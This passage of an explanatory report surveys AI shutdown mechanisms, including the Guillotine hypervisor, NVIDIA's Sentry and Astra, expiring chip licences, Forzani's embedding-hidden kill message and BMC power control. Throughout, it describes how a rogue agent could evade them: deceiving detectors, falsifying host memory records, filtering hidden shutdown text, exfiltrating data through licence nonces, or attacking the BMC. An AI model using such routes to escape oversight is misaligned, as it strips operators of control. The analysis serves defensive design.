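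| Prevent a shutdown | 5 | The other two cannot reach three |
| Restore a system that others shut down | 5 | Five votes are enough |

Suppose each administrator had a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. The attacker would have about a 2.6% chance of controlling at least three, enough to force a wrongful shutdown, and about a 0.02% chance of controlling at least five, enough to block a shutdown. A wrongful shutdown would therefore be roughly 150 times as likely as a blocked one. In practice the chances would probably not be independent, because a model that could persuade one administrator might use the same argument on the rest.

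Lowering the threshold would make it harder for an intruder to block the trigger (the first test) but easier for outsiders to set it off (the fifth), and raising it would do the reverse. If any one administrator could shut the system down, an attacker would have to control all seven to prevent a shutdown but only one to cause it.

If two honest administrators are asleep or unreachable, an attacker who controls three others can block a shutdown, because only two honest votes remain. An operator would need a duty rota to get the full benefit of the five-person requirement.

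The table covers only the votes, but a shutdown can also be triggered automatically. Someone who controls no administrators can force one by cutting the wire between the console and the hypervisor cores, which stops the heartbeat, or by making the hypervisor fail an internal check. These automatic triggers also make a shutdown harder to prevent, since an attacker who controls five administrators would still have to keep the triggers from firing. That attacker could use the votes to bring an offline system back, but after decapitation somebody would have to enter the building with new cables.

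### What Guillotine depends on

Guillotine's trusted computing base is large compared with that of CIDER or GAROTA. It includes:

- the new processor chips and the wiring that keeps the two sides apart
- the hypervisor software
- the cable switches and other physical safeguards
- a detector that decides when the model is misbehaving

The administrators are "partially trusted", meaning the design tolerates the corruption of some of them. Because the model might talk technicians into altering the machine, Mickens and colleagues propose tamper-evident enclosures and regular inspections, which would also look for added hardware. Before loading a model, the console checks that the machine has genuine Guillotine chips running a genuine Guillotine hypervisor.

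The Guillotine paper calls for a mathematical proof that the hypervisor is correct, and cites seL4 and mC2, two earlier systems with such proofs. Guillotine's hypervisor could be simpler than most because it doesn't have to divide one processor among several guests, but it would still have to read and evaluate requests from a hostile model.

The detector is the least developed part of the design, and Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box. Guillotine would supply it with the model's inputs, outputs and internal states, then act on the detector's output. Mickens and colleagues sketch several possible detectors. Some would look for suspicious requests or remove harmful material from the answers, while others would interrupt the model's internal calculations when these entered a problematic region. The definition of "rogue" behaviour is left to other work. If the detector misses an escape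 attempt, the automatic response never starts, and the administrators may have no reason to vote.

Unlike CIDER and GAROTA, Guillotine is only an architecture. Mickens and colleagues describe it in a paper for an operating systems workshop, without a prototype or measurements, and they call their discussion of the dangers necessarily speculative. Guillotine's guarantees remain design goals until someone builds and tests it.

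### OpenShell and Sentry

NVIDIA's system is much closer to being used. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on 28 September, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. An agent here is a program that sends a task to an AI model, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a file, and returns the results so the model can choose the next step. The agent and the model can run on different machines.

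The software half of the system is OpenShell, an open-source program that confines each agent to a sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a sandbox that denies access by default and uses controls in the operating system's kernel to limit the files and networks the agent can reach. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request. The supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. It also holds the real passwords and keys, and inserts them only into requests that pass its checks.

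OpenShell includes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's limits. If they don't, it can give an example of an action they would wrongly allow. The prover can catch mistakes in the rules, but it doesn't check the software that enforces them for flaws. Because OpenShell's sandbox relies on the kernel, an agent that took over the kernel could remove the restrictions.

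NVIDIA intends Sentry, the hardware half, to keep working after such a takeover. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. In NVIDIA's (2026) reference design, agents run on ordinary processors, and their machine can reach the AI model only through the card.

Four pieces of software on the card divide the work:

- **Tower** inspects the traffic between an agent and the outside world in both directions. It is built on Envoy, a widely used open-source program for relaying network traffic.
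- **Argus** reads parts of the host's memory to find out which programs are running and what they are doing.
- **Vault** checks requests for stored files. The card presents network storage to the host as if it were a local disk, so each request passes through the card.
- **Flow** lets developers program the card's circuits to filter network traffic.

Argus must interpret memory that another operating system has arranged. According to NVIDIA, it identifies the host's Linux kernel version and uses a map of that version to find the records of running programs. It then compares the programs' digital fingerprints, files and network connections with what the operator expects. If an AI application normally runs the same few programs, an unfamiliar one is a reason for an alert.

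Argus reads records that the host's kernel writes in memory. An intruder in the kernel cannot change Argus itself but may be able to falsify those records, much as the fake iPhone shutdown deceived the phone's owner. NVIDIA calls the host's memory the "authoritative source of truth" about the system's activity, which is too strong for a hijacked host. The network traffic is better evidence because the card monitors it directly.

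### Astra and the second network

AI servers often have two separate networks. The front-end network connects them to users and applications, and the back-end network connects their GPUs to those in other servers at very high speed. Cloud companies already use DPUs to control the front-end network. If a DPU can cut only that network, a hijacked server can still communicate with other servers over the back-end network.

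BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA presented in January 2026, closes this gap on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 machines. Each back-end network adapter connects directly to the BlueField-4 card, which programs and monitors it. The host's operating system can send data through the adapters but cannot change their settings. NVIDIA describes this as the first arrangement in which a DPU controls all network traffic to and from the computer.

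NVIDIA explains elsewhere that the card sets the rules and the adapters enforce them. Traffic can therefore move at full speed without passing through the card's processor. This arrangement helps with shutdown because one command to the card could close both networks.

Astra's description covers only the network adapters, but the GPUs in an NVL72 rack also exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. To isolate one server from the rest of its rack, an operator would need to know how to close those links too.

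### What NVIDIA documents and what it asserts

NVIDIA explains some of these abilities in enough detail for an engineer to check them. For others it offers a figure or a promise.

| Statement | What NVIDIA provides |
|---|---|
| Argus can list a host's new processes, suspicious connections and program fingerprints | A 2025 deployment guide for the older BlueField-3 card |
| Under Astra, the host cannot configure its own network adapters | A description of the connections and of which part does what |
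| Attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the card's rules | An argument from the separation of the hardware, with no attack test |
| The card can detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that install nothing on the host | A figure with no benchmark |
| Sentry quarantines and stops an agent within milliseconds | A figure with no account of how NVIDIA measured it |

NVIDIA's deployment guide, *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025), shows that memory inspection from a DPU predates Sentry. It also warns that configuring the cards at scale can become "complex and error prone" without a good system for managing them.

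The claim about milliseconds comes from NVIDIA's press release launching the platform. In the release, NVIDIA does not specify whether the time is measured from when an agent breaks a rule or from when Sentry detects the violation, and it cites no independent test. HotHardware, in *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, also found few details about what containment on this timescale means.

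The card can block a forbidden connection almost immediately, because checking a destination against a list of permitted ones requires no judgement about the agent's intentions. Recognising that an agent is misusing a permitted connection is much harder and may take far longer. NVIDIA says the card can enforce its rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. A link at that speed carries 100 megabytes in a millisecond, so a small but valuable file may leave before even a very fast block takes effect. Most agents would use only a fraction of that capacity, but they might have hours before anyone noticed a problem.

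Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* raises the same doubt about whether Sentry can reliably identify every unwanted action. This depends on how the operator writes the rules and on whether the monitoring detects bad behaviour. Sentry can use specialised AI models for that detection, but an agent might learn to deceive them too.

NVIDIA had already released OpenShell by the time of the announcement, but its press release gave no release date for Sentry. HotHardware reported that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers, and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* also noted that it needs supported hardware. NVIDIA says more than 100 organisations are working with the platform's technologies, but that figure does not show how many use Sentry, the hardware watchdog, because customers can adopt OpenShell without it.

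### The two designs against the five tests

| Test | Guillotine | Sentry with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder on the machine cannot block the trigger | Strong on paper: the model has no wires to the supervisor, though it might deceive the detector | Good for fixed network rules; weaker for alerts based on memory that the host's kernel writes |
| The intruder cannot alter the code or circuit that does the work | Strong on paper, if the chips and hypervisor are sound | Depends on the security of the card's own software |
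| The action ends within a known time | No times given | "Milliseconds", without a defined starting point |
| It reaches everything that must stop | Can cut power and cables to the whole installation, but not to copies elsewhere | Cuts the machine's network traffic but may leave its programs running |
| Outsiders cannot set it off | Three administrators must agree, but a broken heartbeat has the same effect | Depends on who can change the rules or cause a false alarm |

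Guillotine does better on the fourth test because it can cut the power. Its hypervisor also refuses network connections from other Guillotine systems, so that two confined models cannot work together to improve themselves. A copy of a model on an ordinary server would escape both measures, so Mickens and colleagues want laws requiring dangerous models to run on hardware like Guillotine's.

Sentry works with existing operating systems and AI applications, an advantage not shown in the table. Guillotine needs new processors, a new hypervisor and software written for its restricted way of reaching devices.

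The designs also differ in what happens when nobody sends an order. Guillotine goes offline when its heartbeat signal stops, whereas NVIDIA describes Sentry as acting when it detects a violation. The Astra description does not specify whether the network adapters block traffic or keep following their last instructions if the card stops working. An operator would have to find this out before relying on the card as a dead-man's switch.

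### What keeps running after the network goes dark

According to NVIDIA's press release, Sentry can "quarantine" and "stop" an agent. Hardwareluxx describes the response more narrowly, as blocking access or interrupting communication. For an agent that depends on a model on another machine, losing the connection has much the same effect as being stopped, because the agent can no longer get its next step from the model.

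Programs that the agent has already started do not need the model, so a script that deletes files or encrypts a local disk could run until it finished. The host's processor still has power, and equipment connected directly to the host may keep following the last instructions it received. If the host also has its own small model, the agent could switch to it and keep working with whatever it can reach locally.

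Work on other machines may also continue. The model can go on serving other agents, and this card cannot stop a program that the agent installed elsewhere before the quarantine. Some systems also split the agent across servers. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents run the loop that calls the model on one server and carry out its actions in sandboxes on another. If an operator isolates only the server with the sandboxes, the loop keeps running and may be able to work through another sandbox.

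Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes a "hardware-backed safety net" rather than a universal off switch, although its headline suggests a full shutdown. To also halt the host, an operator needs a second mechanism, such as a management controller that can cut its power or an off-switch inside the AI chip.

If the operator cuts the network first, the agent cannot spread or send data during the rest of the shutdown, and investigators can still examine the host's memory. If the agent is destroying local data, the operator may prefer to cut the power at once and accept the loss of evidence.

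### If an intruder takes over the DPU

The card's position makes it useful as a supervisor but would also make it valuable to an attacker. Sentry has to read an agent's messages to inspect them, and Argus can read the host's memory, so an intruder who controlled the card's software could read both. The intruder could also suppress alerts, let forbidden traffic through, refuse access to files or disconnect the server.

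NVIDIA presents Astra's "single point of control" as a benefit because operators can apply the same rules to both networks. But one flaw could disable the network filter, the memory monitor, the file checks and the event log in a common-cause failure, in which safeguards that appear separate fail together. NVIDIA also puts BlueField-4 processors in every computing and storage system on its Vera Rubin platform, so the same flaw could exist in thousands of machines.

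The card has far more software to protect than CIDER does. Its main processor has 64 cores and runs the programs that set network rules, manage storage and monitor the host. Tower must also interpret messages from an untrusted agent, which could use them to send harmful input to the supervisor. Management controllers, which have a similar position on a server, have had flaws too.

NVIDIA says the card provides an "attestable" environment, meaning the card can produce evidence of which software it is running. An operator can use that evidence to reject a card with altered software. But if the evidence covers only start-up, then like CIDER's signed statement, it will not reveal a later break-in. NVIDIA's description of Astra does not cover what happens after such a break-in.

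Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA supplies both the processors that run the agents and the system that watches them. Shared designs and update systems make it more likely that a single mistake will affect both. An operator who wants to isolate a server even after losing the DPU needs a separately managed switch at the far end of the server's network cables or independent control of its power supply. Neither the switch nor the power control should accept the DPU's passwords or get software updates from the same source as the DPU.

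## Design studies for AI chips

A server that Sentry has cut off from the network can keep computing because its GPUs still have power. Several researchers have proposed building the off-switch into the AI chip itself (the GPU or a similar processor). Most of these designs use an expiring licence. The chip works only while it holds a recent authorisation signed by an outside party, and it locks when the authorisations stop. CIDER's authenticated watchdog relies on the same principle, but it restarts the device with approved software instead of leaving it locked.

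### Licences that run out

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a "security module" for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip has genuine, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

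CNAS mainly wanted to enforce American export controls. Smugglers were already moving AI chips into China, and a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Most of these designs therefore defend against the chip's owner, who may have it in a laboratory, rather than an intruder in the operating system. A lock that withstands the owner should also withstand the intruder, who can attack it only through software.

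*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to not renew its permission to run, because the owner could block any order to stop. An intruder who controls the host computer could also block such an order.

Like CIDER's tickets, however, licences do nothing to detect an intruder, so somebody still has to notice the problem and stop the renewals.

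### A licence checked by firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip uses it as follows:

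1. At start-up, after the chip has confirmed that its firmware comes from the manufacturer, the firmware looks for an unused licence.
2. It checks the signature and the chip's identity number. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the firmware records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
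5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz, that would last a little under eight days. If the owner switches the chip off early, the rest of the allowance is lost.

Because the check is software, it is only as secure as the hardware that protects it. Without secure boot, an attacker could install firmware that omits the check. Secure boot alone would still accept an old version that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed, so the chip also needs rollback protection, which uses a counter that can only increase to reject earlier versions. It also needs memory that an attacker cannot rewrite, or the owner could erase the record of used licences and reuse the same one indefinitely. Petrie concluded from NVIDIA's documentation that the company's H100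 chip has all three, though the documentation does not show how much of the protected memory is free.

Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's permanent fuses, of which perhaps tens or hundreds are spare. The number of spare fuses matters if the operator wants a fast shutdown, because that requires short licences. If each licence used one fuse and a chip had 100 spare, the fuses would last about two years with eight-day licences, or less if the chip restarted often, but under 17 hours with ten-minute licences. Petrie offers an alternative for chips without suitable memory, which would also avoid this limit. The chip would send a new random number with each request and accept only a reply that contains it.

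Stored licences also delay a shutdown. Petrie recommends letting a chip hold several so that work is not interrupted, but an intruder could use them too. With four eight-day licences stored, a chip could run for a month after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. The regulator could limit the number stored by requiring evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. An owner with the right equipment could still attack the meter's wiring or the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie accepted that risk so the design could be built sooner, since such attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

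### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data left or right.

To obtain a licence, a block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit, then adds to its usage allowance. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the work.

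As with CIDER's tickets, the nonce makes an old licence useless. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new nonce would match any of the 36 trillion earlier nonces would be about 1 in 10^25.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An operator who can power-cycle a server through a separate management controller could therefore cancel any allowance an intruder had saved up. After the restart, the blocks would generate new nonces, and the chip would stay locked until the authoriser answered them. If the power stayed on, the intruder could keep computing until the allowance ran out.

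Petrie estimates that checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, which is most of a block's circuitry. At four transistors per gate, this makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000.

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

The calculation assumes that the blocks' share of the chip's area equals their share of its transistors. It also leaves out the wiring between the blocks and the circuits that collect nonces and distribute licences. Even if these doubled the total, it would be only 1% of the chip. Fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the surrounding logic may be a bigger obstacle than area, and Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the physical design.

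### Why one working lock is enough

An attacker with a laboratory might use a laser or a sudden change in voltage to make a block skip its check, or edit the circuit with a focused ion beam. One success is enough to defeat a single lock, but on Petrie's chip the attacker has to succeed thousands of times without damaging the logic beside each block, because a fault in any necessary part can spoil the whole computation.

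If the attacker had a 99.9% chance of defeating each block, and the attempts were independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker's program needs every block. Petrie writes at one point that an attacker must defeat every block and at another that a majority would be enough, and the true number depends on the layout. An attacker whose program used only unguarded parts of the chip would not need to defeat any. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure several blocks guard each path.

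The design also assumes that the blocks fail independently. Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key, or broke the signature scheme mathematically, could sign licences for all 10,000 blocks. To reduce the risk of such common-cause failures, Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use other cryptographic methods, including ones meant to resist quantum computers.

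One design would use no cryptography. The chip and the authoriser would share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next licence. At one guess a second, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year.

Having many blocks also makes false shutdowns more likely. If one block in a million wrongly stopped working, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this with the methods they already use to test other circuits.

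An intruder in the operating system cannot attack the chip physically with a laser, so one well-isolated block would stop the intruder almost as well as 10,000. The extra blocks mainly guard against the main adversary Petrie considers, a secret billion-dollar project to unlock chips in bulk. A software intruder would do better to deceive the authoriser, steal its key or look for chips without locks.

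An intruder could also use the licensing channel to smuggle out data, because nonces look random and encrypted stolen data could pass for them. Petrie puts the nonces at roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. The blocks whose nonces were replaced would receive licences that did not match, but by then the data would already be outside. This is a particular concern for a data centre that has no other connection to the internet.

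### One guarded processor instead

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a different arrangement, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG. It puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which sits between the chip and everything outside. This "guarantee processor" could enforce more detailed rules than a security block, such as requiring a licence only for very large training runs. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing fuses.

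Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the two arrangements. The scattered blocks have redundancy but are physically exposed across the chip. A single processor is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure, and no published work measures how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through that processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resistance to tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the unsolved problems of licensed chips in general.

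### A message that stops the chip

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes the reverse of a licence. The chip runs normally until it receives an authenticated message, and then a small circuit disables or slows it.

A trusted monitor outside the chip sends the 64-byte shutdown message, and the circuit authenticates it with a secret key stored on the chip. A replay counter lets the circuit reject a message it has already accepted, so an eavesdropper cannot record a shutdown order and reuse it. The circuit has no software interface. It watches data passing from the chip's caches to memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the AI model.

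Forzani wrote the design in RTL, a description of a circuit detailed enough to simulate, and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In both, the circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond at 1.5 gigahertz. That excludes the time the monitor takes to detect a problem and the time the message takes to reach the circuit.

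The cryptographic circuit in Forzani's scheme would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. A millionth of an 80-billion-transistor chip is 80,000 transistors, or two of Petrie's security blocks. But a single circuit lacks the protection of thousands of separate locks. Forzani's scheme also uses the same secret key to create and check messages, so anyone who extracted it from a chip could forge a shutdown order for every chip that shared it. Petrie's main design avoids this weakness because its blocks hold only a public key, which cannot be used to sign messages.

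### Keeping the message from being decoded

Forzani wanted the message to reach the chip without the AI system recognising it, so the thesis hides the 64 bytes in ordinary-looking sentences. When a language model processes a sentence, it turns the meaning into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and Forzani chose sentences whose embeddings carry the bytes. The text must be run through a full language model to recover the bytes, and the circuit can then pick up the result on its way to memory.

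A system that controls its own inputs could probably prevent this, most simply by discarding the text before it reaches the chip. Forzani found that the sentences are detectable because a language model assigns them unusually low probability. The program that decodes them also produces a pattern of GPU activity that differs from normal use, so an intruder could look for that program and refuse to run it.

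The intruder might be able to block the message without detecting it, by having another computer reword all incoming text before the GPU processed it. Rewording would keep most of the meaning but change the embeddings, and a single wrong bit in the decoded message would make authentication fail. Error-correcting codes might repair slight damage, but they would make the text longer and perhaps more conspicuous.

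How much this matters depends on who runs the software around the model. If a company's own server program feeds text to a chatbot, the chatbot cannot discard a sentence before processing it, but the company can also stop the model in the ordinary way. The hidden message would be most useful after an AI agent had taken over the server, and by then the agent could filter what reached the GPU.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) acknowledge that an AI model or a hostile person may try to intercept or block an external trigger. They require the trigger's path to stay within the same protected hardware as the mechanism it activates. In an owner's data centre, a dedicated wire from a separate management controller could meet that requirement and would make the hidden sentences unnecessary. The wire would not help with a stolen chip, because the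 new owner could cut it.

Forzani describes the switch as a toggle. If every new valid message reverses its state, a monitor that receives no confirmation and sends a second order could turn a stopped chip back on. The monitor could safely resend the original message instead, because the replay counter would reject it if the first copy had already arrived.

### Slowing the chip instead

Ma and Forzani consider full shutdown too crude for many alarms, since it also stops harmless work on the same chip. Their design instead slows the chip by restricting its internal memory. They tested it on a simulated NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, and found that the best method depended on what the AI model was doing. Cutting the shared cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% while the model processed a prompt, but made almost no difference while it generated an answer. Making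 the cache eight times slower to respond produced nearly the reverse pattern, reducing performance mainly while the model generated an answer.

The restrictions took between 5,000 and 80,000 cycles to settle, which is far less than a millisecond, and would need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits. In a companion thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) designed a circuit for one of these restrictions, which reduces the number of memory banks available to the GPU's cores.

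An 80% cut in processing speed makes a one-hour job take five hours. That gives investigators more time and makes a false alarm less disruptive, so operators could act on weaker evidence. The slowdown does not stop an agent that needs only a few more commands to do damage.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, which would have to build many of these mechanisms, opposes them. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against kill switches in August 2025, while American lawmakers were considering location checks for exported chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hard-wired control is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, where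 a malicious shutdown could endanger people.

The historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It gave the government a way to read encrypted messages, and researchers found fundamental flaws in it. A licensed chip is only partly comparable, because a licence permits or stops computation without revealing any data. But its security block could also contain a mistake, which could remain in millions of chips for years because no software update could change the circuit.

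"Single point of failure" can refer to two dangers. One is that an attacker defeats a single lock and runs a chip that should have stopped, which Petrie's thousands of blocks address. The other, NVIDIA's main concern, is that an attacker gains control of a single authority and stops chips that should be running. Adding more blocks does not help with this if the same key controls them all.

### Multi-party keys

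Petrie proposes dividing the authority, so that several independent regulators must sign each licence. The arithmetic resembles that of Guillotine's seven administrators, but here the signatures keep the chips running, and refusing to sign stops them. With three regulators, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal to issue licences | Regulators who must refuse or fail to stop the chips |
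|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

If two of the three signatures are required, a thief needs more than one key to authorize the chips, and no single regulator can shut them down. Requiring all three gives the best protection against theft but lets any one regulator shut down every chip, deliberately or by losing a key. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and keeping backup copies in several places, since destroying every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would sign or what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

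### Control by the owner

Another reply is to let the chip's owner hold the key, so that no government or manufacturer could switch the chips off. Under the proposal by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, anyone from the owner to a group of states could be given the power to set a flexHEG's rules. The owner would issue licences from a computer kept separate from the AI servers, and would stop issuing them if a server were hijacked.

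NVIDIA's position leaves room for a lock held by the chip's owner. The company accepts optional software features that the user controls, and its fleet-monitoring software follows that principle. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers choose whether to install the program, which can report a GPU's location but cannot disable the GPU. Sentry goes further because it can stop an agent, but the organisation using the agent sets the limits, as Help Net Security reported. An owner-held lock inside the chip would still be hard-wired, which NVIDIA opposes, but no outside party would control it. NVIDIA compares such outside control to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

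Owner-held keys suit someone who wants to recover a hijacked server. They are useless against smuggling, because a smuggler would become the owner and sign the licences. They also fail if the intruder reaches the authorising computer.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also argues that transparent, owner-controlled mechanisms are not backdoors. The mechanism it defends is a location check that cannot disable a chip, and the group says it, too, opposes kill switches. Its argument therefore supports owner control in general but does not answer NVIDIA's objection to an off-switch.

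### Offline licences

Licensing can work without a permanent connection through which somebody could send commands. In Petrie's firmware version, an owner could email the identity numbers of isolated chips to the regulator and carry the licences back as files. CNAS argues that licensing needs no secret monitoring or insecure back door. CNAS (2024) later cited Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a hardware control that protects customers and deters theft.

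A hacker cannot send a licensed chip a false order to stop, because the design contains no such order. The hacker could still attack the authoriser or cut off its communications until the licences expired. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. A longer licence also lets an intruder keep computing for longer, as a longer countdown does in CIDER.

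A chip's design can also limit the consequences of a wrongful expiry. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a baseline set of computations that a chip would always run, such as small jobs or models that an authority had approved as safe. Under such a rule, a medical scanner might keep working, but so might a small enough AI system. Bugs in the baseline would be hard to fix, because an owner could avoid updating it. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU would run at 1% of its normal performance, which would probably be too slow for a scanner.

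Together, these replies answer most of the objection when an owner wants to stop a hijacked machine in a data centre. They are less convincing for a worldwide licensing system, because a few authorities would still have power over a very large number of chips.

### What exists in silicon

None of these off-switches has reached silicon. The published work has got this far:

| Design | What stops or slows the chip | Stage |
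|---|---|---|
| CNAS's security module | An expired licence | Policy proposal with an example architecture |
| Petrie's firmware version | An expired licence | Written design for existing chips |
| Petrie's security blocks | An expired licence | Written design with an area estimate |
| FlexHEG | An expired licence or a broken rule | Written design |
| Forzani's kill switch | An authenticated message | Circuit description tested with two GPU designs |
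| Ma and Forzani's throttle | A trigger from a separate detector | Simulation of an NVIDIA A100 |

Ansari classes chip off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Some of the components are already in commercial use. The H100 checks its firmware at start-up, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence (Intel On Demand). A chip can enforce a licence this way against ordinary customers, but CNAS warns that commercial versions of these components are not generally built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

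NVIDIA says its chips contain no kill switches. In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 newspaper column, Sharma found no widely documented case of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled a customer's chips over an export violation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that no single button can shut off AI, because powerful systems run across many computers.

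CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If the firms had begun in January 2024, when CNAS published its proposal, the locks would have become common between mid-2029 and early 2032. Chips sold before then would carry at most the firmware version, and an AI system that moved its work to unlicensed chips would escape the lock.

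## Security tests of the management controllers in service

Off-switches inside AI chips exist only as designs, but most data-centre servers already have a baseboard management controller (BMC) that can cut their power. Administrators are likely to try it first when they lose control of a server. Security researchers have tested BMCs since at least 2013, mostly by looking for ways to take them over. Their findings are relevant to three of the five tests for a shutdown mechanism: whether an intruder can block the trigger, whether the intruder can alter the code that carries out the shutdown, and whether outsiders can trigger a shutdown.

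### How a BMC switches off a server

A BMC has independent power and memory, according to Eclypsium, a firmware security company. The server's power supply feeds the BMC a small standby current whenever the server has mains power, so the BMC keeps working while the rest of the machine is off.

Administrators send commands to the BMC through one of two protocols. IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface) is the older one. Redfish, its successor, works like a web service, and nearly all large server makers support it. A forced power-off goes roughly as follows:

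1. The administrator logs in to the BMC over the network and orders it to force the server off.
2. The BMC checks that the account has permission.
3. The BMC signals the board's power circuit. On many boards it does this by holding the same line that the front power button uses. Another wire leads to the reset circuit.
4. The BMC reports that the server is off when the "power good" signal drops.

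These steps do not involve the operating system. Both protocols also have a command that asks the operating system to shut itself down, but a hijacked operating system can ignore it.

The BMC can also turn the server on again, so whoever controls it controls both the shutdown and the recovery. Koo, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, says an attacker with a hijacked BMC could reboot a machine, power it off or reinstall its software.

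### Paths from the server to its controller

The BMC and the operating system exchange temperatures, logs and updates, and each connection between them is a possible route for an intruder.

| Path | Ordinary use | Risk from a hijacked server |
|---|---|---|
| Local command interface | Programs on the server read sensors and change BMC settings | The BMC may accept harmful commands because they come from inside the machine |
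| Internal network link | The server sends Redfish requests to the BMC | The intruder can attack the BMC's web software without using the outside network |
| Shared buses and memory chips | The two computers read sensors, adjust voltages and update firmware | The intruder may alter something the BMC relies on, if the board's maker left it open |
| Shared network port | One cable serves both computers | The BMC may become reachable from the ordinary network |
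| Firmware updates | Administrators can repair the BMC from the server | The intruder may install altered or outdated firmware |

On many servers, someone with administrator rights in the operating system can use the local command interface without a BMC password. This helps an administrator who has forgotten the password, but an intruder who has taken over the operating system can use the interface in the same way.

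One of the more serious findings involved the internal network link. In 2023 Eclypsium reported two flaws in MegaRAC, the BMC software that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to many server makers. One let a requester bypass the password check. The other was a developer tool that ran any code sent to it, which AMI had left on by default. According to Eclypsium's *BMC&C*, an intruder who had taken over the server could attack the BMC through the internal link even if the BMC's network port had no cable in it. The intruder could then lock administrators out of the BMC. Unplugging the management cable would not prevent this and would cut the administrators' own route to the power-off command.

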